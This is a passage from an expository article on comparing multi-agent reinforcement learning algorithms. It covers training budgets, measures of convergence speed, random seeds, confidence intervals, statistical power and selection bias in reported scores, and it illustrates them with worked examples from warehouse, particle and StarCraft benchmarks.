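The shorter off-policy budget may have distorted the EPyMARL rankings of some algorithms more than others. QMIX scored almost nothing in the warehouse after 4 million steps, and it still scored between 0.00 and 0.01 when Papadopoulos and colleagues trained it for 40 million steps on harder versions of the same tasks. Two other off-policy methods, QPLEX and CDS, reached 11.73 and 27.37 on the hard version of Tiny 4p, also with 40 million steps, so off-policy learning can work in the warehouse. MADDPG did better in Tilbury and colleagues' longer runs, though these also differed in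 other ways.

Learning curves can sometimes show whether a longer training budget explains an algorithm's lead, without another experiment. In Pshenitsyn and colleagues' robot experiments, MAPPO was already far ahead of MASAC and MADDPG after about 3 million of its 20 million steps, so its longer budget wasn't the main reason for its lead.

The dispute affects only comparisons between an on-policy and an off-policy algorithm, because MAPPO and MAA2C get the same number of steps as each other under either rule, and so do MADDPG and MASAC.

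### When each rule is right

The right factor depends on how the time for a step divides between simulation and learning. Suppose the program alternates between the two on one machine. Let $c$ be the simulator's time per step, and $u_{\text{on}}$ and $u_{\text{off}}$ the learning time per step for each kind of algorithm. For every step of the off-policy algorithm, the on-policy one can take

$$k = \frac{c + u_{\text{off}}}{c + u_{\text{on}}}$$

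steps in the same time. Here is the result for invented learning times of 0.2 ms on-policy and 2 ms off-policy:

| Environment | Simulator time per step | $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Almost free simulator | 0 ms | 10 |
| Similar to foraging | 0.25 ms | 5 |
| Similar to StarCraft's corridor map | 2.5 ms | 1.7 |
| Physical robots, ten actions per second | 100 ms | 1.02 |

The foraging and corridor values are close to what Papoudakis and colleagues measured on one thread of a laptop processor. With these learning times, the tenfold rule makes training hours equal only when simulation takes almost no time.

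Their argument about fast simulators is therefore weakest for StarCraft. At 2.49 ms per step, simulating 40 million steps on the corridor map takes about 28 hours, compared with 2.8 hours for 4 million. Running ten simulators in parallel would shorten both times but would not reduce the total simulation compute.

Equal numbers of steps are the right budget when experience is slow or expensive to collect, as it is with physical robots, slow engineering simulations and simulators billed by use. An algorithm that needs ten times the experience then takes about ten times as long or costs about ten times as much. A robot taking ten actions per second needs 2.3 days of continuous operation for 2 million steps and 23 days for 20 million, not counting time for repairs or for resetting the scene.

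If the simulator is fast and the user pays for computing time, giving each algorithm equal hours on the same hardware, or equal compute, better reflects the real cost. This budget also penalises inefficient code, which is appropriate for choosing a package but can mislead a study of update rules. For example, an unoptimised replay buffer could make MADDPG lose for reasons unrelated to its gradient.

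### Three definitions of convergence speed

Authors often write that one algorithm "converges faster" than another without defining speed. Let $G(t)$ be the mean evaluation return after $t$ environment steps and $N$ the length of the run. Three definitions are possible:

$$T_c = \min\{t : G(t) \ge c\}$$

$$T_p = \min\{t : G(t) \ge G(0) + p\,(G(N) - G(0))\}$$

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\int_0^N G(t)\,dt$$

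$T_c$ is the number of steps an algorithm takes to reach a fixed score $c$, such as 20 deliveries per episode. It is directly useful to someone who needs that score, provided that the experimenter chooses $c$ before seeing the results.

$T_p$ is the number of steps an algorithm takes to achieve a share $p$ of its own improvement, often 90%. Measuring from the starting return $G(0)$ matters when returns are negative. If a team on Spread starts at −250 and ends at −130, it achieves 90% of its improvement at a return of −142, whereas 90% of the final return would be −117, which is better than the team ever did.

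$A$ is the area under the learning curve divided by the length of the run. The average return over all evaluations approximates $A$. Papoudakis and colleagues reported this average alongside the peak.

Each definition also works with hours on the horizontal axis, and the order of two algorithms can then change. Take an invented warehouse task with a target of 20 deliveries. The off-policy learner reaches it after 1.5 million steps and 3 hours, and the on-policy learner after 12 million steps and 1 hour. One is eight times faster in steps, the other three times faster in hours. A fixed budget turns this into success or failure:

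| Budget | Off-policy learner | On-policy learner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million steps each | Reaches the target | Falls short |
| 2 million and 20 million steps | Reaches the target | Reaches the target |
| 1 hour each | Falls short, at 0.5 million steps | Reaches the target |
| 3 hours each | Reaches the target | Reaches the target |

A slow enough simulator would change which learner trains in fewer hours. If every step took 0.69 ms longer, both learners would need about 3.3 hours. On robots that act ten times per second, collecting the experience alone would take 1.7 days for the off-policy learner and 14 days for the on-policy learner.

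### Weak algorithms that look fast

The share-based measure $T_p$ makes algorithms look faster if they stop improving early. Suppose algorithms A and B both climb from zero to 4 deliveries in the first million steps. A then stays at 4, while B improves steadily and reaches 20 by 8 million steps. A reaches 90% of its final score within the first million steps and B needs about 7 million, even though B's score is never below A's.

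Something similar shows up in Papoudakis and colleagues' results on two StarCraft maps. This table gives each algorithm's average return over training as a share of its peak:

| Map | Algorithm | Peak | Average | Average ÷ peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | MADDPG | 5.85 | 5.15 | 88% |
| corridor | MAA2C | 8.97 | 7.89 | 88% |
| corridor | MAPPO | 17.14 | 13.20 | 77% |
| 3s vs 5z | MADDPG | 5.99 | 5.34 | 89% |
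| 3s vs 5z | MAA2C | 6.68 | 6.17 | 92% |
| 3s vs 5z | MAPPO | 18.17 | 13.09 | 72% |

MADDPG and MAA2C spent most of training close to their peaks because they never learned to do much better. MAPPO's average is lower relative to its own peak, but it is almost 50% higher than the others' peaks on corridor and nearly twice as high on 3s vs 5z.

The fixed-score measure $T_c$ avoids this problem but is undefined for runs that never reach the score. If two of an algorithm's five runs reach the score after 3 million steps and the other three never do, averaging only the successful runs gives 3 million. An algorithm that reaches the score in all five runs after 4 million steps then looks slower. Reporting the number of successful runs alongside their times prevents this misleading comparison.

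### Evaluation intervals, smoothing and horizons

The evaluation schedule limits how precisely we can tell when a run reaches the target. EPyMARL evaluates each run 41 times, which means every 50,000 steps in a 2-million-step off-policy run and every 500,000 steps in a 20-million-step on-policy run. If a run reaches the target between two evaluations, the later one is recorded as the time, so the delay averages about 25,000 steps for off-policy algorithms and 250,000 for on-policy ones.

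Smoothing adds to the delay. If a plot shows the average of the last five evaluations, a steadily rising curve lags by two intervals, which is 100,000 steps in the short run and a million in the long one. Centring the average removes the lag but uses later evaluations, so the curve can start to rise before the agents' performance improves.

Using the same interval for every algorithm, as Gorsane and colleagues recommend, removes this difference in precision. But it also gives the on-policy run ten times as many evaluations, and so more chances to cross the target by luck. If a team whose average return is still below the target has a 1% chance of crossing it at each evaluation, the chance of at least one false crossing is 10% over ten evaluations and 63% over a hundred. Requiring the return to stay above the target for several evaluations in a row makes false crossings much rarer.

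Training two algorithms for different numbers of steps distorts a comparison of their average returns, even when they learn identically. Suppose both rise steadily from a return of 0 to 10 over the first million steps and then stay at 10. The average is 7.5 over 2 million steps and 9.75 over 20 million, because the early learning takes up half of the short run but only a twentieth of the long one.

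Different training budgets may partly explain the Spread results in the EPyMARL experiments. QMIX had the best peak return, −126.62 against MAA2C's −129.90, but a lower average, −154.70 against −144.73. QMIX's average covers 2 million steps and MAA2C's covers 20 million, so the averages don't show that QMIX learned more slowly per step. Comparing both algorithms over the first 2 million steps, and then over the same number of hours, would avoid this mismatch.

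Even with equal horizons, the average over training mixes learning speed with final performance. Suppose one algorithm scores 10 throughout, and another scores 0 for 5 million steps and 20 afterwards. Both average 10 over 10 million steps, but over 20 million the second averages 15 and the first still averages 10. On the particle task Tag, where both on-policy algorithms had 20 million steps, MAA2C had the higher peak (19.95 against 18.52) and MAPPO the higher average (13.78 against 11.93). This could mean that MAPPO learned faster and MAA2C eventually performed better, but the confidence intervals overlap, so both differences may be due to chance.

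### Runs that stop too early

A final score describes an algorithm's performance only at the chosen training length. In Pant and Yu's Apache environment, pooled runs of MADDPG and MATD3 ended with a mean return of about 210,000 after 600,000 steps and about 643,000 after a million. The longer runs therefore gained about two thirds of their final return in the last 40% of training.

A rival algorithm that reached a score of 400,000 by 600,000 steps and then stopped improving would beat MADDPG by almost two to one at the shorter horizon and clearly lose at the longer one. The horizon also changes the measured speed. A run that ends at 600,000 steps has, by definition, already reached 90% of its total improvement by then, while a run that continues to a score of 643,000 is still far below 90% of its total improvement at 600,000 steps.

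The figure for a million steps is the average of five of the six runs, as the other broke down after 36.7 hours. The five ended between 622,389 and 660,488, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain a threefold rise. All these runs used private rewards, because MADDPG broke down with every seed under the shared reward in this environment. They show how much the training horizon can matter for a deterministic off-policy algorithm, but not what budget a shared-reward task needs.

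On-policy algorithms can be just as sensitive to the training budget. In Yu and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, MAPPO's win rate on the MMM2 map was 39 percentage points higher after the full budget than after the shorter one.

A flat curve is some evidence that training has gone on long enough, but it isn't proof. In the warehouse, a team can score zero for millions of steps until a robot happens to complete a delivery. If a curve is still rising, the final score depends on the stopping point, and the experimenter can either extend the runs of every algorithm or limit the conclusion to the stated budget.

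### Simulators on the GPU

The tenfold rule dates from experiments that ran their simulators on CPUs. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) moved both simulation and learning to the GPU. Most of the speedup comes from running many copies of an environment at once. A single JaxMARL copy of Spread ran at 5,500 steps per second, well below the original simulator's 83,000, but 10,000 copies together reached 40 million. For the StarCraft battle 2s3z, the original simulator ran at 83 steps per second, while 10,000 copies of SMAX, a simplified replacement, together reached 2.7 million.

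These are speeds with random actions and no learning. Training times show how much of the gain reaches each type of algorithm. These are mean minutes for one training run:

| Environment | PPO methods | Q-learning methods |
|---|---|---|
| SMAX | 10 | 60 |
| Overcooked | 1 | 10 |
| Particle tasks | 1.5 | 2 |

When Rutherford and colleagues combined results across three environments, with ten seeds per task, the PPO methods scored higher than the Q-learning methods. The PPO method was MAPPO, except in Overcooked, where it was IPPO. The Q-learning method was QMIX in SMAX and VDN elsewhere.

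Rutherford and colleagues give two reasons why Q-learning was slower. One is the balance between collecting data and learning from it. When 10,000 simulators each act once, they produce 10,000 new steps, so MADDPG with one update per 100 steps would have to make 100 updates before the simulators could continue. If it made only one update, with a sample of 1,024 steps, it would use each step about 0.1 times on average instead of ten times, and lose much of the benefit of its replay buffer. Rutherford and colleagues therefore ran fewer simulators in parallel for Q-learning. MAPPO can collect a larger batch instead, although Yu and colleagues found that a batch can become too large to use the steps efficiently.

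The other reason is memory. If ten agents each observe 80 numbers, a replay buffer of a million steps takes about 3.2 gigabytes for the observations alone, at four bytes per number, while a MAPPO batch of 3,200 steps takes about 10 megabytes. Rutherford and colleagues left Hanabi and the largest SMAX battles out of the comparison because the replay buffers needed too much GPU memory.

This evidence suggests that GPU simulation has made on-policy algorithms more attractive when training time matters more than the number of environment steps. The evidence is indirect for the four algorithms compared here, because the experiments include MAPPO but not MADDPG or MASAC. Mava, a similar library, offers a GPU version of the robot warehouse with MAPPO as a baseline, which would be a good place to test the other three.

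Off-policy learning can also be very fast on small tasks. Rutherford and colleagues trained 1,024 separate QMIX runs on a particle task in 198 seconds, while one run took 70 minutes in the older PyMARL library. At that speed, an experimenter can train every algorithm until its curve flattens and plot the results against both steps and hours, without having to choose between equal steps and the tenfold rule. The budget is still hard to choose for tasks like Hanabi, where a single PPO run took 450 minutes even on the GPU, or Pant and Yu's Apache environment, where M3DDPG ran at only two or three steps per second in 2026.

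## Random seeds, confidence intervals and tests

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) gave an early warning against training only a few runs. It reports ten runs of TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, that differed only in their seeds. Each run trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. When the experimenters split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the algorithms were equally good.

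Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, made the same point with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. They compared five runs with five other runs of the same program and got a p-value of 0.031, a false positive at the usual threshold of 0.05.

### More runs or more episodes

Two kinds of chance affect a score. The policies from different runs differ in quality, and a single policy earns different returns in different episodes. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. With $n$ runs and $E$ evaluation episodes per run, the standard error of the average score, which measures how far it typically falls from the algorithm's true mean, is

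$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nE}}$$

More episodes reduce only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_b$ is 4 deliveries and $\sigma_w$ is 10 in a warehouse task:

| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.12 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the noise between episodes alone would give a standard error of only 1. Most of the uncertainty comes from relying on a single seed, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a result an anecdote. With five runs, using ten times as many episodes barely reduces the error. Spreading the same 500 episodes over 20 runs nearly halves it, but requires four times as much training.

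Treating the 500 episodes from five runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.48, about a quarter of the correct value. The protocol by Gorsane and colleagues makes this mistake easy because it specifies 95% intervals "computed over independent evaluation runs" but elsewhere uses "evaluation runs" to mean episodes. The interval should be computed from one score per training run.

### Six margins for the same five scores

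Suppose five training runs score 14, 18, 20, 22 and 26 deliveries, with a mean $\bar x$ of 20. Their sample standard deviation describes how much the runs differ:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar x)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{36+4+0+4+36}{4}} = 4.47$$

The experimenter estimates the standard error from these scores as $s/\sqrt{n} = 2.00$. The standard error shrinks with more runs, while $s$ approaches the true standard deviation.

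A t interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for $s$ being an estimate. For 95% confidence, the multiplier is 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The five scores therefore give 20 ± 5.55.

The bootstrap replaces this formula with resampling:

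1. Draw five scores at random from the five observed ones, with repeats allowed.
2. Calculate their mean.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these means.

There are only 3,125 equally likely draws here, so the result can be calculated exactly. It runs from 16.4 to 23.6. Papers can thus print very different margins for the same runs:

| Margin | Five scores |
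|---|---|
| Standard error | 20 ± 2.00 |
| 75% t interval | 20 ± 2.69 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 20 ± 3.60 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 20 ± 3.92 |
| Standard deviation | 20 ± 4.47 |
| 95% t interval | 20 ± 5.55 |

*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses the mean ± 1.96 standard errors for its 95% confidence intervals. With five normally distributed scores, such an interval covers the true mean only 88% of the time, and with three scores, 81% of the time.

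The bootstrap interval is also too narrow for small samples, because five scores poorly represent the full range of possible runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends bootstrap intervals for scores pooled across tasks, but found them too narrow with three runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) advises against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs.

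*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses the bootstrap by default because the t interval assumes roughly normal scores. Rare failures can make both intervals inaccurate. In the paper's example, about 5% of runs of DQN, a single-agent Q-learning method, failed badly on a simple navigation task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, which makes the mean too high and the interval too narrow. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals. With only five runs, the t interval is safer, and showing all five scores lets readers spot an outlier.

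Papadopoulos and colleagues state that they report 75% confidence intervals. With five runs, the t multiplier for 75% is 1.34, so the interval is 48% as wide as a 95% one. Readers who compare these margins with those of other benchmarks could easily and wrongly conclude that the paper's results are twice as precise.

Some of the reported margins don't look like 75% intervals. In one Overcooked kitchen, the Q-learning method QPLEX has a score of 86.67 ± 122.57. Three runs scoring 0, 0 and 260 would have a mean of 86.67 and a standard deviation of 122.57, calculated with $n$ rather than $n-1$ in the denominator. This entry therefore probably shows a standard deviation over three runs, although the paper describes five seeds.

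### Recovering the runs in the climbing game

A similar calculation is possible for the matrix game with payoffs of 11, 7, 6, 5, 0 and −30. In the 25-round version, Papoudakis and colleagues report 175 ± 54.77 for the Q-learning method VDN and 175 ± 0.00 for MAPPO. They don't list the individual runs, but the payoffs are enough to work them out under one assumption.

Suppose each run settles on one joint action and repeats it for all 25 rounds. Its return must then be 275, 175, 150, 125, 0 or −750. Five runs with a mean of 175 add up to 875, which only five combinations of these returns do:

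| Returns of the five runs | Two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 175, 175, 175, 175, 175 | 0.00 |
| 275, 150, 150, 150, 150 | 50.00 |
| 275, 175, 150, 150, 125 | 52.44 |
| 275, 175, 175, 125, 125 | 54.77 |
| 275, 275, 175, 150, 0 | 101.24 |

VDN's margin matches only the fourth row, so one of its teams found the best joint action, two converged to 7 per round and two to 5. MAPPO's margin matches the first row, so all five of its teams converged to 7. By the same method, MADDPG's 170 ± 10.00 requires four runs of 175 and one of 150.

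The printed "95% confidence interval" therefore extends two standard errors on each side of the mean. With five runs, two standard errors equal the standard deviation calculated with $n$ in the denominator, so readers can't tell from the number alone which formula the code used. Either way, the standard error is half the printed margin. For VDN, the standard error is 27.39, and the proper 95% t interval is 175 ± 76.

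With only a few possible returns, even the t interval is only approximate, and for MAPPO it fails. Its five identical scores of 175 give an interval of zero width, although a sixth run could score differently. A better approach is to count how many runs reached a given outcome. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this with a Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions. When all 50 of its runs succeeded, the interval for the success probability was 92.9% to 100%. For five out of five, it would be 57% to 100%, so MAPPO could still score something other than 175 in a substantial share of runs.

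### An interval on the difference

Comparing two algorithms requires an interval on the difference between their means. If the runs of the two algorithms are independent, their squared standard errors add up. Welch's t-test uses this to compare means without assuming that both algorithms vary equally:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{(SE_1^2 + SE_2^2)^2}{\dfrac{SE_1^4}{n_1-1} + \dfrac{SE_2^4}{n_2-1}}$$

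The degrees of freedom, $\nu$, determine the multiplier for the interval. On the warehouse task Tiny 4p, MAPPO scored 49.42 ± 1.22 and MAA2C 32.50 ± 9.79. Halving the margins gives standard errors of 0.61 and 4.90, so the difference of 16.92 has a standard error of 4.93. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from MAA2C's five runs, so $\nu$ is only 4.1 and the multiplier is 2.75. The 95% interval for MAPPO's lead runs from 3.4 to 30.5.

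The same calculation for three more of EPyMARL's tasks gives:

| Task | MAPPO minus MAA2C | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 4p (warehouse) | 16.70 | 14.0 to 19.4 | below 0.001 |
| Tiny 4p (warehouse) | 16.92 | 3.4 to 30.5 | 0.03 |
| Adversary (particles) | −0.76 | −1.44 to −0.08 | 0.03 |
| Spread (particles) | −3.64 | −7.9 to 0.6 | 0.08 |

MAPPO leads by about 17 on both warehouse tasks. The estimate of this lead is precise on Small 4p, but on Tiny 4p the true lead could be anything from slight to almost twice the observed one. A p-value alone would not show this difference in precision, which is one reason Patterson and colleagues prefer intervals to tests.

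On Adversary, the printed intervals for MAA2C (11.61 to 12.51) and MAPPO (10.92 to 11.68) overlap, but the interval on the difference between their means excludes zero. Two intervals with margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ overlap unless the means are more than $m_1 + m_2$ apart, which is 0.83 here. The margin of the difference is smaller, roughly $\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$, or 0.59. The means differ by 0.76, which is more than 0.59 but less than 0.83.

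Overlap therefore doesn't prove that two algorithms are equal, and neither does a p-value above 0.05. On Spread, the data are compatible with MAPPO being slightly better than MAA2C or almost 8 points worse. To claim that two algorithms perform about equally, an experimenter should decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval on the difference lies within it. VDN and MAPPO have the same mean in the climbing game, but the interval on their difference is about ±76, which is far too wide to support such a claim.

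Readers can also mistake a gap between 75% intervals for a significant difference at the 5% level. If two algorithms have five runs each and equal spread, their 75% intervals stop overlapping at a p-value of about 0.09. In the results of Papadopoulos and colleagues, MAPPO has an apparently clear lead of 402 on Spread with five agents, but whether it is statistically significant depends on what the margins represent. If they are 75% t intervals from five runs, the 95% interval for the lead runs from −53 to 858, which includes zero. If they are standard deviations over five runs, it runs from 96 to 708, which excludes zero.

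Users sometimes need the probability of improvement rather than the difference between means. This is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another, and Gorsane and colleagues recommend reporting it. To estimate it, the experimenter compares every run of the first algorithm with every run of the second and counts a tie as half a win. In the climbing game, VDN's five runs have one win, two ties and two losses against each MAPPO run, so VDN's estimated probability of improvement over MAPPO is 0.40, even though their means are equal.

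### Sharing seeds between algorithms

Pairing can make a comparison more precise without more runs. The experimenter gives run $i$ of both algorithms the same random events, subtracts one score from the other, and calculates a t interval from the differences. If a hard starting layout lowers both scores in a run, subtraction removes the shared effect. With equal standard deviations $\sigma$ and a correlation of $c$ between paired scores, the variance of a difference falls from $2\sigma^2$ to $2\sigma^2(1-c)$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed for the same precision.

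Using the same seed number isn't enough to create this correlation. Patterson and colleagues point out that two algorithms with different networks draw a different number of random values at the start, so a shared generator produces different environments. They suggest separate generators for the agents and the environment. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses the same 50 seeds for all its variants and calculates its intervals from the 50 differences.

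Pairing probably helps less with MAPPO and MADDPG. Their teams soon take different actions and then encounter different situations, even if they started in the same layout. If the correlation is zero, pairing widens the interval, because five differences leave four degrees of freedom while two independent groups of five leave up to eight. The multiplier is then 2.78 instead of 2.31. An experimenter should choose between the two analyses before seeing which one gives a significant result.

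### Testing many pairs

Every additional test adds another chance of a false positive. Comparing every pair of four algorithms takes six tests per task, so with a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive on a single task can be as high as 30%. Across 19 tasks there are 114 tests, and about six would come out significant even if all the algorithms were equally good.

Papoudakis and colleagues tested the best algorithm on each of 25 tasks against the other eight, for a total of 200 tests. Running that many tests raises the risk of false positives. Choosing the best algorithm after seeing the scores raises it further, because the algorithm with the highest average often had lucky seeds.

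The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the four comparisons between MAPPO and MAA2C in the table above, the threshold becomes 0.0125, and only the result on Small 4p remains significant. The correction also increases the number of runs needed to detect a difference of one standard deviation with 80% probability, from about 16 per algorithm for a single test to about 24 with a correction for six pairs.

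Asking a narrower question avoids much of this difficulty. An experimenter who wants to know whether clipping and batch reuse help can name MAPPO against MAA2C as the main comparison before training starts, and treat the other pairs as exploratory. If one pair in a large table looks interesting, new runs of just those two algorithms provide stronger evidence than the original p-value.

### How many runs a comparison needs

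The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. It depends on the number of runs and on the size of the difference relative to the standard deviation between runs. Colas and colleagues estimated the power of Welch's test by simulation, with normally distributed scores and a threshold of 0.05:

| True difference, in standard deviations | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | 20 runs each |
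|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 9% | 19% | 34% |
| 1 | 12% | 27% | 55% | 86% |
| 2 | 37% | 77% | 99% | over 99% |

The standard deviation is 4.5 deliveries, and a difference that large would matter to most warehouse operators. A comparison with five runs per algorithm misses it almost three times out of four. Three runs per algorithm are practically useless for detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, because the test is about as likely to find a real difference of that size as to report one when none exists.

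Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. With five runs per algorithm, the observed gap has to be about 1.5 times the observed standard deviation to count as significant, so published gaps tend to be too large when the true difference is smaller than that. If half of all tested pairs differ by one standard deviation and the other half don't differ, about 16% of the significant results are false positives with five runs per algorithm, compared with about 5% with 20.

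A standard formula gives the approximate number of runs per algorithm:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. For a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, applies this calculation to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99.

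To use the formula, an experimenter needs an estimate of $\sigma$, usually from a small pilot. Colas and colleagues (2018) compared, as an example, two versions of DDPG that explore differently. Five runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, with a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that a test with five runs would miss a real difference of this size 51% of the time, and that ten runs would reduce this to 19%. With ten runs of each, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

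Their calculation assumes a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs for the same power. The pilot can also introduce error. For a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, their method prescribes 17 runs, but only seven if the pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, which can easily happen with five runs. They therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten for a paired comparison. It also bases $\Delta$ on the smallest improvement that would matter, which is better than using the pilot's observed difference because that may be large by luck.

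Five runs can be too few to separate algorithms with similar scores. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe single-agent learning, trained every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The margin of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the mean at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five, which is too wide to separate two algorithms that differ by 10%. *CRAX* describes the gains beyond five seeds as small, but by the t formula, going from five to 20 runs would shrink a margin by more than 60%. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results, so a narrow interval from three runs is poor evidence that an algorithm is consistent.

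Applied to EPyMARL's results, the formula gives different numbers of runs for different tasks. Five runs are ample to show that MAPPO beats MAA2C on Small 4p with those settings. On Spread, about ten runs of each algorithm would detect the difference with 80% probability if the true difference is the observed 3.64. Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten runs as a default, which is reasonable for differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, but 20 is better for a difference of one standard deviation.

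These numbers assume roughly normal scores. When Colas and colleagues compared a skewed distribution with a symmetric one, even Welch's test gave false positives up to about 10% of the time, and more runs didn't reliably fix this. They still found Welch's test more robust than the alternatives, and they recommend a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01. A stricter threshold reduces power, so it requires more runs.

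### The best of 41 evaluations

Even with many runs, an experimenter can bias the score by choosing which point of the learning curve to report. Papoudakis and colleagues report peak returns, each the highest of 41 evaluation points (100 in the matrix games). Such peaks are usually partly due to luck, as is the score of the best of many hyperparameter configurations.

Suppose an algorithm's curve is flat at 20 deliveries for the whole run. The quality of its policies fluctuates between evaluations with a standard deviation of 2, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 10. If the 41 evaluations are independent, the expected maximum is 2.17 standard deviations above the mean. The bias then depends on how the experimenter picks the point and how many episodes each evaluation has:

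| Reported point | Expected score when chosen | Expected score on fresh episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the five-run average, 100 episodes | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| Best point of each run, 100 episodes | 24.9 | 23.9 |
| Best point of each run, 32 episodes | 25.8 | 23.3 |

The last column shows the results of saving the chosen policies and evaluating them again on new episodes. This removes the luck of the original evaluation, which is a larger part of the bias when each evaluation has few episodes. Gorsane and colleagues recommend this step, with 320 new episodes for the best policy instead of the usual 32.

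The re-evaluated score is still above 20 because the saved policies are better than the algorithm's typical policy. A warehouse operator who deploys the best saved policy gets its full benefit, so the re-evaluated score is the right one for choosing a package. However, it overestimates what another run would achieve if training stopped at the chosen step.

This excess can favour some algorithms over others. If an algorithm's policies fluctuated with a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, its best points would average 28.9 instead of 24.9 with 100 episodes, although its typical policy would be no better. More evaluations also raise the maximum. With a 32-episode evaluation every 10,000 steps, the expected best score in the flat example is 27.3 for a run of 2 million steps and 29.2 for 20 million. Re-evaluation lowers these scores to 24.1 and 25.1. EPyMARL avoids this imbalance by using the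 same number of evaluations for every algorithm on a task. Real biases are usually smaller, because curves rise during training and neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

Fixing the reporting point in advance removes the selection. The final checkpoint is the simplest choice, but it can be noisy. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the returns of typical DQN runs had standard deviations of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 checkpoints, and scoring only the final one increased the spread between seeds. Colas and colleagues averaged the last ten evaluations of each run in their 2018 experiments. Averaging smooths out short fluctuations without rewarding an algorithm for them, and it still gives one score per run for the interval or test.

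## What it means for an algorithm to be more stable

Papers disagree about stability as much as they do about returns. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* describes MADDPG as more stable than MAPPO. *Cost Minimization for Space-Air-Ground Integrated Multi-Access Edge Computing Systems* (2025), which studies networks of satellites, aircraft and ground stations, reports "relatively high variance" and unstable learning for MADDPG. The tasks differ, so both descriptions could be accurate. But both are based on training curves, and the pricing curves are smoothed, which hides short swings.

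### Four kinds of variance

"Variance" can refer to four different quantities:

| Kind | What differs | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Across runs | Final returns of separately trained teams | Algorithm, settings and task |
| Within a run | Returns at successive evaluations | The seed |
| Across episodes | Returns from one episode to the next | The trained policy |
| Of the gradient | Updates computed from different batches | The networks before the update |

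Noisy gradients don't necessarily make returns vary more between runs. In Papoudakis and colleagues' experiments, COMA's advantage estimates were very noisy, yet its returns on the StarCraft map corridor (7.75 ± 0.19) varied less across runs than those of the other eight algorithms, because all its runs did similarly badly. Likewise, the proof that centralised critics can make gradients noisier doesn't imply that MADDPG's final returns vary more between seeds.

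### What a shaded learning curve shows

The shaded band around a learning curve usually shows the spread across runs at each evaluation, or a confidence interval based on that spread. It doesn't show whether the same runs stay high or low throughout training.

Suppose five runs of algorithm A each cycle through 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 deliveries, staggered so that no two runs have the same value at the same evaluation. Five runs of algorithm B each stay at a different one of these values. At every evaluation, both algorithms have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 7.9, so their plots look identical. But every run of A produces a policy that makes 30 deliveries, while only one run of B does. If each run is first averaged over five consecutive evaluations, the standard deviation across runs falls to 0 for A and stays at 7.9 for B.

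Fluctuations within a run, with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, add a third term to the earlier $\sigma_b$ (between runs) and $\sigma_w$ (between episodes). If they are independent, the standard deviation across runs at one evaluation of $E$ episodes is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_t^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{E}}$$

Averaging over $k$ independent evaluations divides the last two terms by $k$. With values of 4, 2 and 10 deliveries, the same algorithm produces these standard deviations:

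| Episodes per evaluation | Unsmoothed | Average of five evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 32 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
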